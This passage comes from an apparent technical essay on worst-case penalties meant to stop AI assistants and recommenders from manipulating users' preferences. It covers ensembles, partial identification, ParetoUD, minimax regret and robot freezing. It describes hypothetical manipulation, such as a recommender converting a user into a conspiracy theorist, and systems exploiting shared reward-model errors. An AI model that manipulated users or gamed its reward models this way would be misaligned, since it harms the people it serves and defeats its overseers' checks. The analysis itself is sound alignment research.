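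The other method, RSVF, does not require the set to contain the true table. Robust planning uses a table only to calculate the expected value of the next state, so a set is safe if it includes a table that makes this value at least as unfavourable as the true table does. In the example of the 50 people, if only the average upward shift matters, a uniform prior leads to a posterior probability of 95% that the true average is below about 0.25 levels. A set whose worst table reaches 0.25 is then large enough, while the worst table in the L1 ball reached 0.86.

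The number that matters depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the set, so the problem is circular. RSVF starts with a guess at the values of the states, builds the smallest ball that is safe for those values, solves the robust problem, adds the new values to its list, and repeats until the solution is safe. The loop may never stop, in which case the designer can fall back on the simpler Bayesian ball.

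In a test with one action and five possible next states, the Hoeffding ball and the simpler Bayesian ball never produced an unsafe estimate, although 95% confidence allows them 5% of the time. RSVF produced them 5% of the time, as intended. In two full decision problems, no robust method produced an unsafe estimate, so even RSVF was more cautious than it needed to be. Petrik and Russell choose the worst table separately for each state and action, so with user models the worst case can again be a composite person who trusts the assistant in one state and defies it in the next.

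### Ensembles of user models

Designers cannot put an L1 ball around a transformer's forecast of six months of preference change, so they usually train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and use the differences between them to represent the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure uncertainty in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. In the simplest ensembles, the members differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Designers can also train each member on a different resample of the logs or give the members different architectures.

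To compute a worst-case penalty, each model in the ensemble predicts the preference shift under the policy and under the baseline, and the penalty is the largest difference between the two across the models. An ensemble has no stated probability of containing the true model. It is more useful when some models catch the manipulative policies that others miss. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of missing such a policy. All five miss it 0.24% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time, the same as a single model, if they always err together.

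### How often members share an error

Reward models are the best-studied case. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task. For each task, the 25 models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They diverged on the outputs of systems optimised against one of them, especially if their pretraining differed. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also worked better. When the largest reward models picked the best of many candidate summaries, the choices beat the original system's summaries 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model.

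All the models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but about half of the assistant's answers were lists after training against the ensemble. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves a system far from the training data, to regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They also tried the lowest of the five scores, which corresponds to applying the largest penalty, and found it worse overall than milder rules such as the mean.

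Using models with different architectures and suppliers diversifies an ensemble less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. Designers who discard the weaker user models may therefore lose much of the ensemble's diversity.

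*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. Across 568 questions, the errors of three leading language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The pattern also appears without language models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the combined COVID-19 forecast from many contributors had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, compared with 67% for the best single model.

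Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert such correlations into an effective number of members. J members with an average error correlation of ρ average out error as well as

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula the three forecasters count as about 1.2. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, a panel of four reward models counted as about 1.5.

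These figures measure the benefit of averaging or voting, but a worst-case penalty needs only one member to detect the manipulation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Taking the maximum over members can therefore work where a vote fails, though it also keeps every member's false alarms. Cases that every member misses, like the remaining 1.6% here, matter more than their frequency suggests, because training pushes a system toward them.

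### Why agreement proves so little

An ensemble cannot detect its own shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels that score responses, and the argument is short. Let each member's score be the true quality q, plus an error c common to all members, plus an error $u_j$ of its own:

$$r_j=q+c+u_j$$

If q rises and c falls by the same amount, every score stays the same. The members' disagreement depends only on the $u_j$, so we cannot use it to tell a good response from one that they all overrate. If the members predict preference shift instead of quality, c could be a tendency of every user model to underestimate how suggestible lonely people are.

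Separating the two takes a lot of outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that uses two outside measurements of quality whose errors are unrelated. On mathematics problems, where they could check answers exactly, 80 pairs of responses gave a bound too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight bound would need about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended prompts, where judging quality is a closer analogue to preference shift, their two outside measures had a correlation of −0.21.

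Ensemble members can also disagree widely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial variation among ten reward models that shared the same foundation and dataset and differed only in a small final layer. But wide disagreement on some inputs is little evidence that the models disagree enough on the inputs that matter.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured that gap for an ensemble of five predictors of a walking robot's movements. The members' disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at a hundred steps, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of true errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, when 68% should have. This was partly because the released code gave every member the average of all the predictions as its next input, so differences between members could not accumulate. When Singh let each member continue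 from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

The same lesson applies directly to user models, so each should follow its own simulated person from start to finish. The remaining shortfall is harder to fix. Singh rescaled the spread using known errors, which restored the right coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. That matters for a worst-case penalty because it is a maximum over models and so depends on the extremes. Rescaling also requires known errors, which nobody has for preference shifts.

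### Sim2Rec: a recommender trained on many simulators

*Sim2Rec* (2023) describes a recommender trained on a set of user simulators that generate different patterns of user behaviour. The system learns to recognise which pattern a user follows and adapt its recommendations to it. The paper reports significant improvements in synthetic environments and on the ride-hailing platform DiDi.

It targets long-term engagement and aims to make the best decisions for every variant of user instead of preparing for the worst one. The design is still a useful precedent, because a policy that infers what kind of user it is serving can be more cautious with suggestible users than with others.

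Simulators trained on similar logs can share errors, especially about recommendations missing from the logs. Testing on a held-out simulator would then not be an independent check, because that simulator could reproduce a false gain. A platform could detect such errors about engagement by measuring it in a live test, but it has no comparable way to measure preferences.

### Language models in the role of users

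Designers can now easily assemble a varied ensemble by asking different language models to play the user. *SimRec* (2026) changed only the language model behind its simulated shoppers. Compared with Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-5.1 improved all three measures of the recommender's performance, while Kimi-K2.6 improved one and lowered the other two. These results show that simulators differ, but not which is closest to real shoppers.

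Comparisons with real people suggest that such an ensemble would be biased toward cooperative, predictable behavior. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and that more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully, so waiting for better models may not help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which prompted models were more predictable and cooperative than human users.

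Choosing simulators deliberately may work better than adding more of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* takes a first step by pairing simulators so that one covers some of the behaviour the other misses. Training on real logs also helps. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a simulator trained on large engagement logs predicted engagement better on average than a general model many times its size. But the test covered only engagement signals and comments, and a simulator can predict those perfectly while modelling preferences incorrectly.

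### What more logs cannot settle

*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) criticizes earlier user simulators for modeling clicks, skips and purchases while offering little insight into how people decide. This matters for a preference-shift penalty because logs record only choices, so two user models can fit them equally well and still give different estimates of how far a person's preferences moved.

Suppose the log-odds that a person picks a political item over a cooking one equal β times their preference for politics over cooking, where β measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. After a month of political content, the log-odds rise from 1 to 2, so the person picks politics 88% of the time instead of 73%. If β stayed at 1, their preference rose from 1 to 2. But their preference may have stayed at 1 while β doubled, because they got better at finding what they wanted. Both explanations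 predict the same clicks, so more click data cannot distinguish them.

The opposite case is worse for a penalty. If the liking doubles while β halves, the clicks do not change, so an ensemble whose members all treat β as constant would estimate no change in the liking.

Statisticians call this partial identification: even unlimited data of the available kind leave several models standing. Xue and Sun give a clean example for systems that change the data they predict. Let φ be the settings of the deployed system, and suppose that people's responses Z follow

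$$Z=Z_0+A\varphi$$

where $Z_0$ is the response when every setting is zero and the matrix A gives the effect of each setting. If the platform has tried settings $\varphi_0,\dots,\varphi_K$ and seen average responses $\mu_0,\dots,\mu_K$, all it knows about A is that

$$A(\varphi_k-\varphi_0)=\mu_k-\mu_0\quad\text{for each }k$$

The data determine A only along the directions the platform has already tried. Xue and Sun wrote this for responses that a platform can observe. Applying it to preferences is a generous extrapolation, because the averages $\mu_k$ would themselves have to be inferred.

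Suppose a feed has two settings, the share of political items and how closely the feed tailors them to the user. The platform has only ever raised both together, by one unit each, and a measure of liking for politics rose by 0.5. The two effects must then add up to 0.5, but they could be 0.25 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0, or 4 and −3.5. If a new policy raises only the share of political items, these three models predict shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 4. Data from another million users on the same two versions of the feed would give the sum to several decimal places and shrink the L1 ball almost to a point, but the range of predictions would stay just as wide.

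An ensemble can easily fail to reveal this range. Suppose a designer trains several copies of this model by gradient descent, each from its own small random starting values. Since the two settings always moved together in the data, every training step changes both effects by the same amount. The copies therefore all end up close to 0.25 and 0.25, and predict a shift of about 0.25 for the new policy. Resampling the logs doesn't help, because the two settings move together in every resample too. The copies agree because of how they were trained, but the designer could easily take their agreement as evidence that the effects are known.

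A designer who suspects such a gap can look for it on purpose. Instead of training copies and hoping that they differ, the designer searches among all the models that fit the logs nearly as well as the best one, and takes the one that predicts the largest shift:

$$\max_{M}\ D_M(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log L(M)\ \ge\ \max_{M'}\log L(M')-c$$

Here L(M) is the probability that model M gives to the logged data, so this is the worst case over a likelihood region of whole user models. In the feed example the worst case has no upper limit, because an effect of 400 fits the logs as well as one of 4, provided the other effect cancels it. A bound has to come from outside the logs. If experts judged that neither effect can exceed 1 in size, the worst-case shift would be 1, four times what the ensemble predicted. A trial that changed only one of the settings would measure the shift directly,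 but it would expose real users to the policy in question.

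## Theory: why wide sets make nearly every action look manipulative

Careful designers end up with large ambiguity sets. The range for mere exposure alone spans a factor of seven, and in the feed example the logs put no upper limit on the shift. Each model that designers add can raise an action's worst-case penalty but never lower it, while the penalty for doing nothing stays at zero as long as the baseline is computed separately under each model. Once the set is wide enough, a system trained on the penalty does best by never acting.

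### The effect of one more model

The worked example reaches that point with its fourth model, M4, which describes the most suggestible person of the four. Under M4, the penalties are 4 for a single suggestion and 8 for pushing. The table shows each action's worst-case score as the set grows.

| Models in the set | N: do nothing | A: suggest once | B: push repeatedly | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
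| M1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| M1, M2 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| M1, M2, M3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | A |
| M1, M2, M3, M4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | N |

Adding M2 changes nothing, because its penalties are no larger than M1's. Adding M3 rules out pushing, and adding M4 also rules out the single suggestion. A set containing only M4 would give the same scores as the last row, so the other three models no longer affect the decision.

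The worst-case rule also ignores how likely M4 is. If designers instead gave M1 a 99% chance and M4 a 1% chance, and used the average penalty, pushing would score 2.94 and the assistant would push. Ignoring these probabilities lets the rule protect a small suggestible minority, but it also gives a far-fetched model as much weight as a well-supported one.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. When designers add a model M′ to the set, the worst-case penalty of a policy π becomes

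$$\max\{D_{\max}(\pi),\,D_{M'}(\pi)\}\;\ge\;D_{\max}(\pi)$$

and for the inaction policy π₀ both terms are zero. In the joint version of the objective, the score is a minimum over models, which also can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. There the score for inaction can fall too, if the models disagree about its benefit.

Doing nothing scores highest when every other policy has a weighted penalty larger than its benefit under at least one model in the set, and that model can differ from policy to policy. Suppose a single friendly suggestion has a benefit of 3, repeated pushing has a benefit of 5, and silence scores 0. Each unit of preference change beyond the baseline subtracts 1 from the score. In model P, people change by 5 units after a single suggestion but only 2 after repeated pushing, because they stop listening. In model Q, they change by 1 unit after a single suggestion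 and 9 after pushing. Under P alone the assistant should push, for a score of 3, and under Q alone it should suggest once, for a score of 2. With both models in the set, the worst-case score is −2 for a single suggestion and −4 for pushing, so the assistant stays silent, even though silence isn't the best choice under either model alone. Choosing at random between the two actions doesn't help, because the best mixture still scores about −0.2.

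The chance that at least one model vetoes an action rises quickly with the size of the set. Suppose 10% of all plausible models would rule out an action, and the designers draw the set at random. The action has a 35% chance of being allowed by all the models in a set of ten, and a 0.5% chance in a set of fifty. Real user models resemble one another, so useful actions would be allowed more often than this, but only because the models share the same errors.

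Rectangular sets, with their composite people, also add width that nobody's uncertainty justifies.

### A charge on the size of every action

Xue and Sun give a toy example in which the effect of widening the set can be calculated exactly. A system has one setting φ, between −1 and 1, where 0 means leaving things alone. People respond with a number z, and the loss is φz. Under the nominal model, z has a normal distribution with mean a₁φ + a₀ and variance σ², so the expected loss is φ(a₁φ + a₀). If a₁, a₀ and σ² are all 1, the expected loss is φ² + φ, which is lowest at φ = −0.5, where it equals −0.25.

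Now let z follow any distribution within a KL radius ρ of the nominal one. For a normal distribution, the dual formula for the worst-case loss simplifies to

$$\inf_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{\varphi(a_1\varphi+a_0)+\frac{\sigma^2\varphi^2}{2\mu}+\mu\rho\Big\}=\varphi(a_1\varphi+a_0)+\sqrt{2\rho\sigma^2}\,|\varphi|$$

Robustness adds a penalty proportional to the size of the action, regardless of its direction. The results below are for all three constants equal to 1.

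| Radius ρ | Added cost per unit of action | Best setting φ | Worst-case loss | Loss if the nominal model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best setting remains 0 at any larger radius. When φ is negative, the adversary does the most damage by lowering the average response by √(2ρσ²). At a radius of 0.5 that is a drop of 1, which cancels a₀, the only reason to move φ away from zero. If φ stays at zero, the loss is zero however people respond. The same is true of the manipulation penalty for inaction.

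The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so the first bit of widening has the most effect. A quarter of the radius that stops the system is enough to halve its action. The penalty also grows with how much people's responses vary, and if σ² were 4 instead of 1, the system would already stop at a radius of 0.125. Because the penalty is proportional to |φ| and not to φ², its slope doesn't shrink as the action gets smaller, so the best setting reaches exactly zero instead of just getting close.

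The robust setting is more cautious and has a lower worst-case loss. At a radius of 0.125, its worst-case loss is −0.06, compared with 0 for the original setting of −0.5. At a radius of 0.5, its worst-case loss is 0, compared with 0.25 for the original. If the nominal model is correct, however, the robust setting gives up a quarter of the possible gain at the smaller radius and all of it at the larger one.

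A preference-shift penalty can take the same form. Let a be how hard an assistant pushes, with a benefit of a − a², and suppose each unit of pushing shifts the person's preferences by k units beyond the baseline. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and the largest k in the set is k_max, the best choice is a = (1 − k_max)/2. As the set widens and k_max rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the best a falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0, so the assistant pushes less well before it stops pushing altogether.

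### A test that every version of the person must pass

Inaction can also score best when designers know how people will respond. In their 2024 paper on dynamic-reward MDPs, Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know the dynamics and ask whose preferences should count. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can rate any action, including those taken while the person is in another state.

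A recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which changes his reward function. In his natural state, he gives 10 points to each step at which the recommender does nothing and −100 to each exposure to conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to each step at which it does nothing and 100 to each exposure. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 to natural Bob and −300 to influenced Bob, while three exposures are worth −300 to natural Bob and 300 to influenced Bob. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

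Their cautious answer is a condition called unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged by R_θ from start to finish. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

where Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. In other words, every self the person could become must consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Each exposure in place of inaction costs natural Bob 110 points, so any policy with even a small chance of showing him a conspiracy theory fails. Inaction is the only policy that passes.

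The ParetoUD objective is to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Designers do not have to weigh one self's gains against another's losses on a common scale or decide in advance which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Unambiguous desirability rules out real faults, such as the one in another of the paper's examples. A person's original self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self is more easily pleased and gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step. A system that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment will still influence them, because influencing them once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25 points, compared with 10 for two steps of inaction.

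Often, though, the test rules out everything except inaction. Carroll and colleagues work out the ParetoUD policy for five small examples, and in four of them it is inaction. The exception is Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5, while the original Charlie rated his at −1. This policy passes the test, but Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess.

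ParetoUD does best in another example, where Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor's cook self and teacher self disagree about which is better, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so under ParetoUD the assistant should persuade Taylor one way or the other.

Carroll and colleagues also examine an objective closer to a preference-shift cap. It forbids any policy that makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction, which amounts to a cap of zero. Its solution is inaction in all five examples, even though the designers know the dynamics perfectly. A strict enough cap can therefore keep a system from acting even without an ambiguity set. When only inaction passes ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers may need to ask whether to build the system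 at all, which is a sensible conclusion for a recommender that converts Bob.

### Uncertain judges and uncertain responses

The set Θ contains reward functions that judge an outcome, whereas the ambiguity set of a worst-case penalty contains models that predict one. A designer could well be unsure about both. A policy would then have to satisfy

$$EU_{\theta,M}(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_{\theta,M}(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every }M\in\mathcal M$$

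With four selves and ten user models, that makes forty conditions.

An action can also fail under the two ambiguities together even if it would pass under either one alone. In the single-suggestion example, each unit of shift beyond the baseline now means an extra hour a week spent on whatever the assistant suggested. An easygoing self and a busy self both value the suggestion at 3 and doing nothing at 0. The easygoing self doesn't mind the extra hours, but the busy self counts each one as a loss of 1.

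| Judge | Value under M1 (0.5 extra hours) | Value under M4 (4 extra hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing self | 3 | 3 |
| Busy self | 2.5 | −1 |

If the designers are sure of M1, both selves approve of the suggestion. If they are sure that the person is easygoing, the suggestion is allowed under both models. If they are sure of neither, the busy self under M4 vetoes it.

The definition of Θ links the two ambiguities more closely, because the selves a person could become depend on the dynamics. If designers add a model in which a few videos can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, they add a more pessimistic prediction and, on a broad reading of Θ, the conspiracy theorist's reward function as another standard for judging policies. Carroll and colleagues note that each added reward function makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy, so an extra user model can shrink the set of acceptable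 policies in both ways.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Successor Features* that methods for handling changing rewards usually assume shared dynamics, while methods for handling changing dynamics usually assume a fixed reward. They train one system to handle both. On unseen combinations in a grid world, it reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 91.3% for a version trained only on varying dynamics and 86.8% for one trained only on varying rewards. One term in their error bound multiplies the mismatch in dynamics by the size of the reward weights, so the two kinds of error compound. But they optimise average performance because they consider worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, so their results don't show how often a worst-case version would act.

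### Does robustness alone make alignment trivial?

Kanwal and Tran conclude from ParetoUD that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers also specify how to evaluate changes in preferences. They argue that inaction always passes the test because it leaves the reward unchanged.

Inaction passes the test because the test compares it with itself, not because it leaves preferences unchanged. In the framework of Carroll and colleagues, preferences can change under inaction. For example, influenced Bob returns to his natural state if the recommender leaves him alone. An action that passes is also not necessarily chosen. In Taylor's case, inaction passes, but persuading Taylor is chosen over it because persuasion is better for every self. The outcome is trivial only when nothing except inaction passes.

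Part of the criticism carries over to sets of dynamics models. Inaction has the same advantage there, because its shift is compared with itself and its penalty is always zero. If designers included every conceivable model, almost anything an assistant might say would profoundly change the listener under at least one of them. Designers need some basis other than robustness for deciding which models to leave out.

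But benefits can outweigh a penalty, whereas unambiguous desirability gives every self a veto. Natural Bob could block a policy that left him a hundredth of a point worse off, however much the other Bob gained. Under a worst-case penalty, an action is acceptable if its benefit exceeds the weighted shift in the least favourable model. Suppose preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 10 and the penalty has a weight of 1. No model can then predict a shift larger than 10, so an action with a benefit of 12 is acceptable whatever models the set contains. Converting the units in a recipe would also be acceptable, because it doesn't change what the cook wants under any plausible model. Whether the penalty makes a system useless therefore depends on how the largest shifts in the set compare with the benefits of the system's actions. The cap version is closer to Kanwal and Tran's description, since any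 one model can be enough to rule out a policy.

In another respect, the penalty is the harsher rule. It applies to persuading Taylor to become a cook under every model that predicts Taylor's wants will change, even though every possible version of Taylor approves.

Kanwal and Tran would supply the missing structure by limiting particular harms, such as conflict between a person's immediate wants and long-term values, or outcomes the person later regrets. But predicting conflict or regret also requires a model of how preferences change. If designers applied these limits to the worst case across a wide set of such models, nearly every action would again look manipulative.

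### Robots that freeze in crowds

A similar problem occurs in robots that move among pedestrians. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes part of the problem to overly conservative predictions of where each pedestrian might go, which together block every route. No single pedestrian has to block every route, just as neither P nor Q alone was enough to silence the assistant.

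The robot's performance falls before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) counts a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder form of freezing. It cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not literally freeze until the density reached 0.55. In Xue and Sun's toy example, the action likewise shrinks before it vanishes.

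Hard limits seem to make this problem worse. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compares several planners in a narrow corridor. With one pedestrian, a robot under a hard constraint took 16.8 seconds to reach its goal, while robots under two softer rules took 6.8 and 7.2 seconds. In closed spaces, when the planner accounted for uncertainty about pedestrians, the hard-constraint version either found no feasible path or collided with someone. With several pedestrians in the corridor, however, the robots under softer rules passed closer to people, at 0.28 and 0.18 metres compared with 0.42 under the hard constraint. A manipulation cap is also a hard constraint, although it always leaves inaction available.

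Trautman and Krause's main finding, that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing, complicates the parallel. Even a robot that knew exactly where each pedestrian was heading could fail to find a gap in a dense crowd, because people make gaps by stepping aside for one another. A planner that treats pedestrians as independent moving obstacles leaves out this cooperation.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested the explanation in 488 runs. A planner with a model of cooperation did about as well as human operators at nearly one person per square metre. A planner without one behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so it did not err only by being too cautious. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman argues that the two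 unsuccessful planners capture the main features of nearly any existing method, which would mean the result applies beyond those two planners.

For a worst-case penalty, this suggests checking whether every model omits the same human response before blaming the width of the set. People can tell an assistant to drop a subject, or check its advice with a friend. If no model includes such reactions, all the models may overstate the effect of pushing, and deleting the most extreme one would not correct the rest. Designers could also easily overestimate users' resistance. Unlike a robot's engineers, who find out at once when a pedestrian fails to step aside, a platform's designers may never find out that a user failed to resist.

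### When doing nothing also does harm

So far inaction has been the safe option, with a score of zero. An example in Carroll and colleagues' paper makes that doubtful. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, Diana does not want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

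Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theory. ParetoUD therefore leaves Diana on the couch, which her energised self rates at −100 per step. Many people would shield Bob but nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. They aren't obviously right about Diana, who may have good reason to want to be left alone. But if they are right, doing nothing is harmful, and the test can never reject it.

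What counts as "doing nothing" is also partly a convention. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inaction policy because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A platform whose existing feed was full of clickbait could use that feed as its baseline, and clickbait would then have a penalty of zero.

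Designers can correct some of this by counting the harm of inaction as a negative benefit. If doing nothing had a benefit of −2 in the worked example, it would score −2 with all four models in the set, and the single suggestion would win with −1. This covers harms like lost sleep or missed work, but the penalty still ignores any harm that consists of the preference drift itself.

Suppose the designers add a fifth model, M5, in which people drift 10 units towards gambling if left alone but only 4 after a single suggestion. The penalty for the suggestion under M5 is |4 − 10| = 6, so its worst-case score falls from −1 to −3. Doing nothing still scores 0, so adding M5 strengthens the case for doing nothing, even though M5 is the model in which doing nothing causes the most harm.

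## Theory: cautious rules that leave room to act

With M1 to M4 in the ambiguity set, the worst-case penalty keeps the assistant silent, even though a single suggestion scores well under three of the four models. Designers who find that too cautious can change the decision rule, leave out the least plausible models, or compare feeds instead of modelling users. Only some of these alternatives let the assistant speak, and those provide less protection against manipulation.

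### Minimax regret

An action's regret under a model is how far its score falls short of the best score available under that model. The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. If $U_M(a)$ is the benefit of action a minus its weighted penalty under model M, the rule is

$$\min_a\;\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big[\max_{a'}U_M(a')-U_M(a)\Big]$$

In the worked example, the best available score is 3 under M1 and M2, 1.5 under M3 and 0 under M4.

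| Action | Regret under M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| A: suggest once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: push repeatedly | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

So the assistant makes the suggestion. Unlike the worst-case penalty, regret includes what is lost by staying silent if M1 or M2 is right. Whichever of the four models is true, making a single suggestion scores within 1 point of the best the assistant could have done.

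With this rule, designers lose the guarantee that the user is never worse off than with no assistant, since the suggestion scores −1 under M4. The rule also treats a missed benefit as being as bad as a harm of the same size. Designers who think manipulation is worse than unhelpfulness can raise the penalty weight, but at a weight of 2 the rule already selects silence again, because the largest regret is 2 for silence and 5 for the suggestion.

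Extreme models can still change the choice. If M4 predicted that a single suggestion would shift the person by more than 6 units beyond the baseline, the suggestion's largest regret would exceed 3, and silence and pushing would tie for the lowest at 3. In the earlier example with models P and Q, the largest regrets are 3 for silence, 5 for the suggestion and 6 for pushing, so an assistant that has to pick one action says nothing.

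The rule's choice can also change when an option it rejects is added. Suppose the assistant could also run a campaign of emotional pressure with a benefit of 8. M1 and M2 predict that the campaign shifts people by only 2 beyond the baseline, while M3 and M4 predict 18. The campaign's largest regret is 11.5, so the rule rejects it. But the campaign raises the best score under M1 and M2 to 6, which raises the suggestion's largest regret to 3.5. The largest regret for pushing stays at 3, so the assistant now pushes. A system with many manipulative options could favour moderate manipulation in this way. The worst-case penalty avoids this problem because it scores each action on its own.

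### Regret against a baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare a policy with a fixed baseline policy $\pi_B$ instead of the best one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big]$$

The baseline scores zero here, so the new policy is no worse than the baseline under any model in the set. If the set contains the true model, the new policy is no worse than the baseline in reality.

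Both returns are computed under the same model, as the two halves of a preference-shift penalty should be. The usual test is stricter: it accepts a new policy only if its worst return beats the baseline's best return. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies include an uncertain step worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline either way. The usual test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the improvement. Under the same-model comparison, the gain is 1 in both cases.

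In the worked example, this rule picks whichever action is the baseline, so its guarantee is only as good as that baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, a single suggestion loses 1 point under M4 and pushing loses 3, so the assistant stays silent. If the platform's assistant already pushes and the designers use that as the baseline, silence loses 3 points under M1 and the suggestion loses 0.5, so the assistant keeps pushing.

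The rule is more useful for policies that cover many situations. It can change the policy where the models are accurate and keep the baseline elsewhere, so an assistant could help with recipes and stay out of politics. Petrik and colleagues tested an approximate version on a simulated website where actions could change a customer's stage of a visit and level of satisfaction. With little data, a policy computed as if the estimated model were accurate could be much worse than the baseline, while their method reliably improved on the baseline. ARMOR, an offline reinforcement learning method, makes a similar comparison, called relative pessimism.

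Petrik and colleagues used an approximation because the exact problem is NP-hard even on (s,a)-rectangular sets. The approximation treats the model's predictions for the baseline's actions as exact. This is reasonable when the data come from the baseline policy, as they would if the baseline were a platform's current recommender. But a preference-shift penalty is more likely to use a random feed as its baseline, and the assumption is poor for a feed the platform has never run.

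### Leaving out implausible models

Designers can also keep the worst-case rule but apply it to a smaller set of models. Suppose they give M1 to M4 weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If they keep only the first three, which hold 95% of the weight, a single suggestion wins again, with a worst-case score of 1.5.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent around such a cut-off. The agent weights its models of the world by how plausible they are given everything it has observed. Starting with the most plausible, it adds models to a set until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. With the weights above, the assistant's behaviour depends on β as follows.

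| Threshold β | Models kept | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | M1, or M1 and M2 | B: push repeatedly |
| From 0.8 to just under 0.95 | M1, M2, M3 | A: suggest once |
| 0.95 or above | All four | N: do nothing |

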